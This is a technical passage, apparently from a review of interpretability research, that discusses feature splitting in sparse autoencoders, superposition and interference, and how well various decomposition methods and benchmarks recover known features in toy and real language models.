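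If the autoencoder has room for only one latent, the best it can learn is a broad "bracket" latent along (1, 0), which leaves a squared error of 0.25 for each bracket. With room for two, it can learn "bracket in code" and "bracket in prose", which reduces the error to zero with still only one active latent per bracket. As with the eggs and cubes, one combined latent has a lower sparsity penalty (about 1.12) than separate latents for the bracket and its context (1.5). A larger dictionary can lower the sparsity penalty in the same way for finer and finer distinctions.

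Whether such a split is misleading depends on which directions the later layers read. If they read only the first, the network has one bracket feature that the autoencoder has divided. If they also read the second, the network uses the context as a feature too, and each narrow latent combines it with the bracket.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* looked for splitting in transcoders trained on its small language model. Dictionaries of about 32,000 latents had several times as many latents in use as dictionaries of about 4,000, roughly in proportion to their size. A comparison of the latents' directions indicated that many were splits of existing ones, which the counts alone could not show because larger dictionaries might also find more features. The paper reports no such growth for its own method, parameter decomposition, and presents this as an advantage.

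Ablation can help distinguish split latents from copies in the network. Copies carry the feature on the same inputs, so removing one has little effect on any of those inputs. Split latents tend to be active on different inputs, so removing a "bracket in code" latent removes the bracket feature in code but leaves it intact in prose.

Averaging the damage over all inputs can hide this difference. If a feature has split into 1,000 equally common latents, removing one affects only a thousandth of the feature's occurrences, so the latent looks as dispensable as a spare copy. It is safer to measure the damage only on inputs where the latent is active.

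## Why small networks with few known features are easier to decompose

Anyone who had built the bracket network in the last example would recognise "bracket in code" and "bracket in prose" as pieces of one feature, because they would have put only one bracket direction there. Researchers have this advantage with every toy model, and methods that recover the features of toy models often do worse on language models. It is tempting to blame size alone, but typical toy models are easier for at least six reasons:

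1. The researcher fixes the list of features, so there is a right answer.
2. The training target requires nearly every feature, so few are incidental.
3. Features occur independently of one another and about equally often.
4. Few features are active at the same time.
5. The network has little spare capacity, and so little room for copies.
6. The researcher knows how many features there are and how often they occur, and can choose a method's settings to match.

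A network's size does not by itself determine whether it meets these conditions. A small network trained on ordinary text fails to meet most of them, and a researcher could build a much larger network that meets most of them.

### How many features are active at once

When only one feature is active, the activation points in that feature's direction. In the pentagon model, each of five features is present on 5% of inputs, so when a given feature is present, the other four are all absent with probability 0.95⁴, or 81%. Most activations therefore lie on five rays from the origin, and a researcher could find the feature directions by plotting the points.

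Suppose there are 3,200 features, each present on 0.625% of inputs. Each feature is rarer than in the pentagon model, but on average 20 are present at once. When a feature is present, the probability that no others are is 0.99375³¹⁹⁹, or about two in a billion. Only about four in 100 million inputs would contain exactly one feature, so any method has to work out the features' directions from mixtures of them.

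Mixtures also make the features harder to read, even for someone who knows their directions. The overlap between two random directions of length 1 in *n* dimensions has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/*n*. If 20 features with the value 1 are active in 100 dimensions, the reading of an absent feature is the sum of 20 such overlaps. This sum has a variance of 20/100 and so a standard deviation of about 0.45, compared with a signal of 1 for a present feature.

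Suppose a researcher counts a feature as present if its reading is above ½. This correctly identifies 17 or 18 of the 20 features that are present, but it also counts about 420 absent features as present. Raising the threshold to 1 cuts these false alarms to about 40 but misses half of the features that are present. The table shows the same calculation for other sizes, treating the noise as normally distributed.

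| Features | Active at once | Dimensions | Noise | Absent features that read above ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 20 | 100 | 0.45 | about 420 |
| 3,200 | 20 | 500 | 0.20 | about 20 |
| 3,200 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.10 | almost always none |
| 64,000 | 400 | 2,000 | 0.45 | about 8,400 |

The noise depends on the ratio of active features to dimensions. Adding dimensions removes the problem if the number of active features stays at 20, but doesn't help if that number grows in proportion.

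There are better methods than reading each direction separately. Elhage and colleagues point to compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics which shows that one can often recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter one if nearly all the numbers in the long list are zero. Recovering features this way generally requires considering them all together. A standard sparse autoencoder computes each latent's activation in a single step, so it is less able to correct for the other latents.

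### Small networks are more squeezed

One objection to this argument is that larger networks should be easier to decompose, because features overlap most in the smallest ones. The pentagon's non-neighbouring directions overlap by −0.81, while two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about ±0.1. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space also grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

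Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a known limit on how well any arrangement can do. Among *ν* directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√[(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))]

The root-mean-square overlap between directions is at least 0.61 for five directions in two dimensions and at least 0.098 for 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions. Even with the best arrangement of the 3,200 directions, the overlap would be only slightly lower than with random ones.

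Their own toy model, which has up to 10,240 features, resembles the one by Elhage and colleagues. When it stored all its features in overlapping directions, its error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions. They report that four families of open language models also store many more things than they have dimensions and fit the same pattern.

The pentagon model is easy to decompose despite its severe overlaps, because its features rarely occur together. If each feature were independently present on half of all inputs, it would appear without the other four only about 6% of the times it was present, and the trained model would probably not store all five.

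Whether wide language models are in the easy part of the table depends on how many features they have active at once, and nobody can count those directly. The dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B used 80 to 320 latents at a time in 2,304 dimensions. If those latents were equally strong features in random directions, the noise would be between 0.19 and 0.37. This range is only a rough guide because the researchers chose the number of active latents.

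### Overlapping directions and features that occur together

Widening a network can reduce the overlap between feature directions, but it doesn't change which features tend to occur together in the data. Features that often occur together are hard to separate even if their directions are at right angles.

For example, suppose feature A is present on 5% of inputs. Feature B is present on 90% of the inputs that contain A and on 5% of the others. Their directions *a* and *b* have length 1 and are perpendicular. A researcher who knows only about A might estimate its direction by averaging the activations with A present and subtracting the average with A absent. The result is

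a + (0.90 − 0.05)b = a + 0.85b

The cosine similarity between this estimate and the true direction is only 0.76. Ablating the estimated direction would remove 58% of the squared length of *a*, but also 42% of the squared length of *b*. If performance then fell, the researcher could not tell which feature the task needed.

To correct the estimate, the researcher needs to compare inputs that differ in A but not in B. More inputs of the same kind would not help. Inputs with A alone make up only 0.5% of the data, and finding them requires knowing about B. In a toy model, the researcher knows about B and can also generate data in which A and B are independent.

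Features in real data also differ greatly in frequency. Word frequencies, for instance, roughly follow a power law, in which a few words are very common and most are rare. In some of their experiments, Liu and colleagues made the frequency of the *i*-th most common of 1,000 features proportional to 1/i, with one feature active per input on average. The most common feature is then present on about 13% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.013%. If the features are equally strong when present, leaving the rarest one out of a dictionary adds a thousandth as much reconstruction error as leaving out the most common.

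These experiments also show that knowing which features are in the data doesn't tell us which ones the network stores. By changing weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks the weights, Liu and colleagues could make a network store nearly all 1,000 features or only about as many as it had dimensions. In the second case, the network mostly kept the common features. A fair test of a decomposition method therefore has to check which features the network stored, and shouldn't count it as an error when the method doesn't find the others.

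### Using the known answer

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, tested one method, L3D, on four toy models and on parts of two real networks. For each input, L3D computes a gradient that describes how small changes to the weights would move the network's output towards or away from its output on another, randomly chosen input. It then learns a set of directions in weight space, which the researchers call subnetworks, so that a few of them can approximately rebuild each gradient. The error in the table is the length of the part of each gradient that the subnetworks fail to rebuild, divided by the length of the gradient.

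| Network | Parts expected | Subnetworks allowed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces 5 features through 2 dimensions | 5 | 5 | 19% |
| Computes 10 weighted sums of 10 features through 5 dimensions | 10 | 10 | 6.4% |
| Computes weighted sums of 30 features that occur in groups of 5 | 6 | 8 | not given |
| Squares each of 5 numbers | 5 | 5 | 32% |
| One attention block of an 8-million-parameter language model | unknown | 100 | 40% |
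| One block of MobileNet-v3-small, an image classifier | unknown | 100 | 23% |

The image classifier had a lower error than the network that squares five numbers, so error does not simply rise with size. But the researchers could check more in the smaller networks. In the smallest model, each subnetwork matched one feature, and its direction was almost exactly parallel to the true one, despite the error of 19%. Chrisman and colleagues attribute that error to interference between features that are active together, and expect less of it in wider networks. In the second model, they used the subnetworks to estimate the weights the network had learned to apply to its inputs, and the estimates closely followed the true values (r² = 0.92).

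In the real networks, the researchers could only look at the inputs that each subnetwork affected most. One subnetwork in the language model mainly affected the word after "Thank", and another the word after "Once upon". Most of the 100 subnetworks seemed to have a description of this kind. The image classifier's subnetworks were harder to interpret, even though the error was lower, and 40% of them were never used. These experiments were preliminary, with little computing power and fairly arbitrary settings, so they are weak evidence of how well the method could work. But without a known answer, even a much lower error would not show that the subnetworks match the parts the network uses.

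The toy models also show how much the settings matter. Chrisman and colleagues always let L3D use an average of 10% of its subnetworks per input. With five subnetworks, that is only half a subnetwork, which they think explains much of the 32% error on squaring. They could tell the setting was too low because they knew how many calculations each input involved.

With only three subnetworks on the squaring task, L3D found three of the five calculations and separated them cleanly. A researcher who did not know that there were five would see three convincing parts and some unexplained error. For the grouped features, the correct number was six, but training with exactly six subnetworks often got stuck on a poor solution. With eight, L3D found the six groups and left two subnetworks unused. Knowing the true features helps a researcher recognise a bad choice of subnetwork number, even though the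 true number of features is not always the best choice.

The grouped model also shows entanglement through the data. The five features in a group were always present or absent together, so L3D returned one subnetwork for each group. The researchers wanted this result, but it would have been misleading if they had been looking for 30 separate features.

### Task and data matter as well as size

An earlier method failed on language models after some success on simpler tasks. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, wanted to describe each layer using only directions that affect later computation. Their method has two main steps:

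1. Find the principal components of a layer's activations, discard those that hardly vary and rescale the rest to have equal variance.
2. Measure how small changes along each direction alter the next layer. Rotate the directions to line up with the strongest effects, and discard those with almost no effect.

The method starts from the last layer and works backwards. It assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, which rules out superposition.

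One test used five small transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Across the five networks, ordinary PCA found about 14 directions in the middle layer that varied but seemed irrelevant to the answer, while the new method found three. Another test used small image classifiers with two hidden layers of 60 neurons each. The new method found a single direction in each layer that largely separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several directions.

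The animal–vehicle direction also passed a causal test. When the researchers set the direction to its average value for the correct category, the classifier's overall accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

On GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text. Most of the others the researchers examined had no clear meaning, and the directions were no more interpretable than those from PCA. The results for TinyStories-1M, a language model with 1 million parameters, were similar or slightly better. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method failed because language models do use superposition.

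TinyStories-1M was harder to decompose than the addition networks, probably because even simple children's stories contain far more features than addition does. Width cannot explain this pattern, because the residual stream of TinyStories-1M has 64 dimensions and those of the addition networks have 128. But TinyStories-1M also has eight layers instead of one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

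The addition networks also cast doubt on the idea that small networks have few incidental or redundant features. Unlike the toy model by Elhage and colleagues, the addition networks do not have to reproduce their whole input, and some of the directions found in them with PCA have no apparent effect on the answer.

Trained networks also do the same job in several ways. A network can add two numbers *x* and *y* modulo 113 by treating them as angles on a circle and giving each possible answer *a* a score proportional to cos(2πk(x + y − a)/113). In principle, one frequency *k* is enough, because the correct answer always gets the highest score. But with a single frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong one scores 0.9985. Trained networks combine several frequencies, which widens the gap. Each frequency gives the same answer the highest score, though they are not exact copies,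 and a network with 128 dimensions has room for several.

#### A tiny language model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and computer code. All its tokens and internal features share a 256-dimensional residual stream. The paper expands the model into direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder latents and possible outputs. The strength of each connection depends on how much the direction one item writes overlaps with the direction another reads. Where directions overlap by accident, the model has a connection that training would have had no reason to create for its own sake.

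After the token "IN", for example, the strongest direct connection pushes the prediction towards "utions". This continuation never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make the predictions worse. It has little effect because other parts of the model outweigh it. A researcher who assumed that the strongest connections show what the model has learned about spelling would be misled.

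Turner and colleagues tried to remove such accidental connections by ranking all 331 million by their effect on the output. Deleting the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3, but left about 100 million connections. In a random sample of connections, 47.6% improved the predictions on average, although many had tiny effects. Keeping only the top 1% damaged the model badly.

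So a network can be tiny by current standards and still be hard to decompose. The researchers think a different set of features might give a simpler description, and note that some of their transcoder's latents respond to several unrelated things. The difficulty may come from both the transcoder's dictionary and the model.

### Sparse connections

One way to deal with accidental connections is to train a network that has few connections of any kind. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

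They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that still performed well with every other part fixed at its average value. On average, these sets had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the corresponding sets from an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

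Widening the network while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same made it better at predicting code and made the sets for individual tasks smaller. A wider network with the same number of connections has fewer per neuron, so each neuron is less likely to mix unrelated features. In these experiments, the number of connections was a better guide to how hard the network was to decompose than the total number of parameters.

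The explanations can be detailed. When the network closes a string, for example, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The relevant parts have 41 connections in total, and the task needs nine of them.

In another task, the model must close the right number of lists, one or two. The researchers found that the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and the full model did make this mistake. So did ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests they use a related method.

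Sparse networks still contain some redundancy. While simplifying the bracket example by hand, Gao and colleagues sometimes removed duplicate parts and scaled up the ones that remained. For harder tasks, individual concepts were still spread over several parts that also had other functions. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and nobody has yet kept them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

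The small sets may also misrepresent the network they come from. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on short stories and mostly found smaller sets in sparse models too. But the search also worked on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. About 30 parts were enough for over 95% accuracy on this task, while the sensible version, with "she" and "he", needed about 10 for similar performance.

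Drori also searched for the parts that choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. The two people always had different genders in the examples used for the search, so a set of parts could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Many of the sets did this, and they failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right on 81% of those prompts.

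This criticism applies to the search, not to sparse training. Drori replaced the removed parts with zeros instead of averages because zeros gave smaller sets, and later suspected that averages might have been more faithful. It is not yet known whether the sparse models would keep their full advantage under a stricter search.

The 2026 study *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* provides some evidence that does not rest on comparing the sizes of these sets. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these transformers each have an understandable role, far more than in ordinary models.

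### Does a large network have one list of features?

All of this assumes that a large network, such as a language model, has a definite list of features, even if nobody knows what is on it. That is a hypothesis, whereas a toy model has such a list because the researcher wrote it.

Elhage and colleagues give one reason to expect such a list to exist. They suggest that an ordinary network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger, sparser network in which every feature has its own neuron. The list would then consist of the larger network's features. They also argue that some features are more natural than mixtures such as "cat plus car", because those features form reliably in different networks.

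Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary network's activations, the ordinary network became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar edit for choosing between a colon and a new line had a weaker effect. These results show that a sparse network can be trained to share some variables with an ordinary one, but not that only one sparse network would fit.

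The case for a single list also tends to run together two claims. There is good evidence that networks represent many features as directions. It is a much stronger claim that everything a network computes consists of such directions, each with a clear meaning of its own. There are several reasons to doubt it:

- Concepts have no obvious natural size. "Dog" could be one feature, or there could be one for every breed.
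- Some variables may make sense only as steps in a calculation. A counter that tracks how often a step has been repeated need not correspond to any property of the input.
- A network can follow a rule without representing it. A chess program might always move knights legally because of many small habits, with no single feature for how knights move.

A network might also use two lists of features at once. Suppose one layer represents "furry" along (1, 0) and "large" along (0, 1), and represents a bear as (0.6, 0.8). One later calculation reads "furry" to predict whether someone with allergies will sneeze. Another reads "large", for houses as well as bears. A third reads the bear direction to retrieve the fact that bears hibernate. On an input about a bear, the three readings are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the network uses all of them.

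No dictionary can have all three readings as its latent activations and still rebuild the layer by adding them up. The sum would be

0.6(1, 0) + 0.8(0, 1) + 1(0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)

which is twice the actual activation. Halving every latent would correct the sum, but then none of the latents would have the value that the later calculations use. The dictionary has to describe the bear either as a bear or as something furry and large. This goes further than the example of the eggs and cubes, where the network itself used only colour and shape.

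The problem grows with the number of concepts. Suppose a network places 1,000 animals in a space of 50 attributes. A dictionary with one latent per attribute may need 50 connections for every calculation about a particular animal, while a dictionary with one latent per animal may need 1,000 for a calculation about size. Both make some of the network's simple calculations look complicated.

One view is that only the attributes are real features here, because the network cannot represent a bear separately from them. It could not tell a bear from another animal that was equally furry and large. The opposing view is that the bear direction still has a special role, because the network stores facts about bears. One could describe those facts in terms of attributes, but the description would be hard to follow, as would a description in terms of individual neurons.

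It is unclear how common this arrangement is in real networks. The example shows only that features can be single directions, each readable and used, without forming one dictionary. A method that starts from the calculations could in principle find the animal and attribute directions separately, because it would not have to reconstruct the activations from both at once.

Researchers can still test whether a particular task depends on the bear direction or on "large" without settling whether there is a complete list of features. In a toy model, recovery is the share of the ground-truth features that a method finds. Recovery is harder to define in the animal example, where the total number of features could be 50, 1,000 or 1,050, depending on what counts as a feature.

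## What sparse autoencoders recover when features are many

Korznikov and colleagues tested how well sparse autoencoders recover known features by running them on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, one for each feature. To make an activation, they switched each feature on or off at random, multiplied the directions of the active features by strengths that varied moderately around 1, and added the results. On average, 20 features were active at once.

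They trained four designs of autoencoder, which differ mainly in how they keep most latents inactive:

- *TopK* keeps the same number of latents active on every input.
- *BatchTopK* keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active latents than others.
- *JumpReLU* learns a threshold for each latent and sets activations below it to zero.
- *Matryoshka* trains a series of nested dictionaries, in which the first latents have to rebuild the activations as well as they can without the rest.

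Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, both matching the true numbers. The researchers compared each feature's direction with that of the nearest latent, in two versions of the data.

| How often features occur | Design | Explained variance | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally often | TopK | not given | 99.9% |
| All equally often | The other three | about 0.67 | almost none |
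| Some far more often than others | TopK | about 0.71 | 43% |
| Some far more often than others | The other three | about 0.71 | 7–9% |

When all 3,200 features were equally frequent, only 3 had a matching BatchTopK latent (cosine similarity above 0.8), yet the autoencoder explained two-thirds of the variance.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

A dictionary can explain much of the variance without matching the features, because 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space include some that partly align with almost any activation. Even if the directions are random and unrelated to the features, the best one typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with a given activation, so one latent can account for 0.35², or 12%, of the activation's squared length. If each further latent did as well on what remained, 20 latents would leave only 8%. In practice the later ones do less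 well, and an ordinary encoder has to choose all 20 at once. Even so, an explained variance of 0.67 is weak evidence that the latents match the features.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on every input leaves less room for such alternative solutions.

### Common features and rare ones

In the second version of the data, the researchers drew each feature's probability from a range of 10⁻⁵·⁵ to 10⁻¹·², spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the rarest feature appears about 3 times in a million samples and the most common about 63,000 times. They chose this range to imitate the long tail of rarely active latents in dictionaries for real models.

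At these frequencies, leaving out the most common feature adds about 20,000 times as much reconstruction error as leaving out the rarest. The table shows the consequences for the whole list.

| Part of the list | Share of all feature occurrences |
|---|---|
| Commonest 8% of features | 55% |
| Commonest 43% | 99% |
| Rarest 50% | 0.7% |

An autoencoder could miss half of the features and lose less than 1% of the variance. All four designs recovered almost only the most common features. Matryoshka found slightly more features of intermediate frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

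The three weaker designs explained 71% of the variance, although the features they recovered account for only about 55% of the activity. The difference presumably comes from latents that match no single feature but still help reconstruct the activations.

### Correlated and nested features

Unlike these features, real ones don't occur independently. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial activations with more realistic statistics. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Of these, 10,880 are arranged in 128 trees, in the way that "golden retriever" falls under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". A feature in a tree can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. There are also weaker, random correlations among features generally.

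The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect a real model to have more features than any dictionary has latents. At most a quarter of the features can then have a latent of their own. The scores measure the quality of the latents and not how much of the list they cover:

- The *direction score* pairs latents with features one to one and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs.
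- The *detection score*, F1, treats each latent as a detector for the feature nearest to it. If *P* is the share of the latent's activations that are correct and *R* is the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects, F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

The Matryoshka autoencoder had the best scores on both, although its reconstructions were poor. Its detection score peaked at about 0.88, but linear classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained enough information to do better. Allowing more active latents raised *R* but lowered *P*.

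Stronger correlations between features raised explained variance for most designs but slightly lowered the detection score. The earlier example of features A and B, where B is present on 90% of the inputs that contain A, shows how this can happen. Suppose both features have strength 1, their directions *a* and *b* are perpendicular, and the dictionary has room for one latent, active whenever A is present. If the latent points along *a*, the average squared error on those inputs is 0.9, because the reconstruction omits B, which is usually present. If the latent instead contributes *a* + 0.9*b*, the error falls to 0.09, but the latent's cosine similarity with *a* is only 0.74.

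#### Matching Pursuit

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time. At each step, the autoencoder picks the latent that best fits what remains of the activation and subtracts its contribution. This should help with overlapping features, because each choice takes the previous ones into account.

Matching Pursuit produced the best reconstructions but matched the features poorly. The pentagon from the first section shows how this can happen. When features 1 and 3 are present, their directions add up to about 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. Matching Pursuit would pick feature 2 and subtract that amount of it, leaving no remainder. It would reconstruct the input perfectly using a feature that is absent, and miss the two that are present.

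A related pattern appeared when the number of dimensions varied between 1,536 and 256. With fewer dimensions, features overlap more, and the other designs explained less variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its direction and detection scores fell. A more flexible encoder can use accidental overlaps to improve the reconstruction without finding the features.

#### What causes the failures

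Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the problem lies in the autoencoders and their training, since every feature in their data is a direction by construction. Their results therefore can't be blamed on features not being directions, a common excuse for failures on language models. But with four times as many features as latents, a mixture such as a + 0.9b can be optimal under the training objective, so better training would not remove it unless the objective changed too. The researchers accept that narrow dictionaries encourage mixing and regard this as the problem that new designs should solve.

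Which design looks best also depends on the test. Korznikov and colleagues trained their four designs on the same artificial data and averaged the cosine similarity between each true feature and its best-matching latent. TopK scored 0.64 with 20 active latents and 0.83 with 100, while Matryoshka scored lowest, at 0.31 and 0.38. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso left TopK out of their comparison, used a different score, and modified how Matryoshka was trained.

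### Partly random dictionaries on real models

For a real model, Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an autoencoder scores when part of it cannot learn. An autoencoder has an encoder, which sets the latents' activations, and a decoder, which holds their directions. The researchers made three restricted versions:

- *Random decoder*: the directions stay at their random starting values.
- *Nearly random decoder*: each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
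- *Random encoder*: the encoder's weights stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on three tests. In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described latents and predicted their activations from the descriptions, much as Llama did for Heap and colleagues. In the probing test, a classifier had to recognise a concept, such as a profession or a language, from a single latent. In the editing test, they copied latent activations from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A perfect edit would make the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it gives for Paris.

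The table gives results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents. Guessing gives 0.5 for interpretability and probing.

| Version | Explained variance | Interpretability | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Nearly random decoder | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |

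The best restricted version for each test scored 0.87 on interpretability (0.90 with full training), 0.69 on probing (0.72 with full training) and 0.73 on editing (0.72 with full training). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests do not show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

However, no single restricted version was that good at everything. The random decoder did well on probing but badly on editing, and the nearly random decoder did the reverse. The nearly random decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value and still have one of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that value, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In 2,304 dimensions, nearly every feature is almost perpendicular to a given starting direction, so each latent had considerable room to move towards a feature.

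Partial learning of this kind doesn't fully explain the results. When the researchers raised the required similarity to 0.95, a latent could have a similarity of at most about 0.31 with such a feature. Probing scores still fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and editing scores from 0.73 to 0.68.

The researchers repeated the comparison on a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B. In these tests, the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, and the restricted ones scored 0.48 to 0.52. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. Neither kind of autoencoder therefore seems to have been much use for editing, and their similar scores are poor evidence that the two are equally good.

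Full training gave a statistically significant advantage in all 30 repeated comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Training evidently improves the dictionaries, but often by less than one would expect if an autoencoder with random parts could not find features.

### Testing the benchmarks

A near-tie could mean that two dictionaries are equally good or that the test cannot distinguish them. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the second possibility for six tests in SAEBench, the standard collection. In one check, he damaged a good autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B to see which scores fell. He either shuffled the decoder, so that each latent received another latent's direction, or replaced all the weights with random ones while keeping the number of active latents about the same.

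| Test | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Removing a bias from a classifier | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Affecting one class and not others | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder ruins the reconstruction but doesn't affect probing or interpretability, because those tests use only the latents' activations. This helps explain the earlier results, since the version with a random decoder had an encoder that learned from the data, and the probing score measured only that encoder.

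The editing test detected both kinds of damage. The score fell to 0.29 when all the weights were random, while the restricted versions that Korznikov and colleagues trained scored between 0.55 and 0.73 at the same layer. The test can therefore identify a dictionary that has learned nothing, but it is much less sensitive when half of the autoencoder has adapted to the other half.

Chanin also checked the scores against the true features in the artificial data from *SynthSAEBench*. He trained 35 autoencoders, whose direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, and added an oracle that contained the exact directions and activations of 4,096 features. On the bias-removal test, which comes from the SHIFT method described earlier, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than the oracle. When the test removed 500 latents instead of the usual 10, its results had a correlation of −0.64 with the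 direction scores, so better dictionaries tended to do worse. The test of affecting one class and not others showed almost no correlation at its usual setting (−0.03).

Probing was more reliable, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.76 for single features that the dictionaries had room for. But with 16 latents, almost every autoencoder exceeded 99% accuracy whatever its direction score, so accuracy no longer helped distinguish them. Chanin could not check interpretability or editing in this way, because artificial activations come with no text to describe and no language model to edit.

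Random variation is another problem. Chanin estimates that two single runs must differ by about 0.035 on the standard probing test with one latent for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is smaller than that, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which lowers the threshold. Chanin found that a version of the test with 113 datasets instead of five required a difference of only 0.004.

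### Agreement between runs

Without a list of true features, researchers can still check whether separate training runs find the same latents. Chanin reports that Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (2025), found only about 30% of features in common across runs with different random seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found a more encouraging result in GPT-2, where about half of the latents were highly stable, but the two studies tested stability differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

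The amount of data matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They paired the latents one to one, once by their encoder weights and once by their decoder directions. A latent had a *counterpart* if both pairings chose the same partner. It had a *strict match* if both cosine similarities were also at least 0.7. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

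| Design | Tokens | Counterpart | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| Standard ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| Standard ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| Standard ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

After 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens, and several other scores changed little or went up and down. A researcher looking only at those scores could stop training long before the latents had settled.

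Having a counterpart in the other dictionary means little. In one pair of moderately similar latents, the first responded to medical words and the second to mathematical expressions, code and lists. In a very similar pair, both responded to comparative words, such as those followed by "than". Two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe also have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. The runs probably shared their initial weights, so some of the agreement may come from that rather than from the data.

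The comparison also lacks a ceiling, which would be the share of latents that two runs on 500 million tokens have in common when their seeds differ. If that share were only 30%, a 29% match at 50 million would be about as good as one could expect. Ghosh and colleagues prove that runs on more and more data will converge on the same dictionary under certain conditions. These include that training finds the best dictionary and that only one dictionary is best, ignoring the order of its latents. If several very different dictionaries do equally well, more data will not determine which one a run finds.

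#### Are latents basic units?

Researchers often treat the latents of sparse autoencoders as basic units that they can label, count and edit one at a time. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues disputed this in *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis* (2025). A canonical list of units would be the single correct one, so any good dictionary should recover it. The evidence from different seeds makes it doubtful that present autoencoders do this, as does feature splitting, which changes the list whenever the dictionary grows.

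A weaker claim is that latents are meaningful in groups. Ghosh and colleagues cite Lan and others, who found that dictionaries span similar spaces even across different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents are consistent with this claim.

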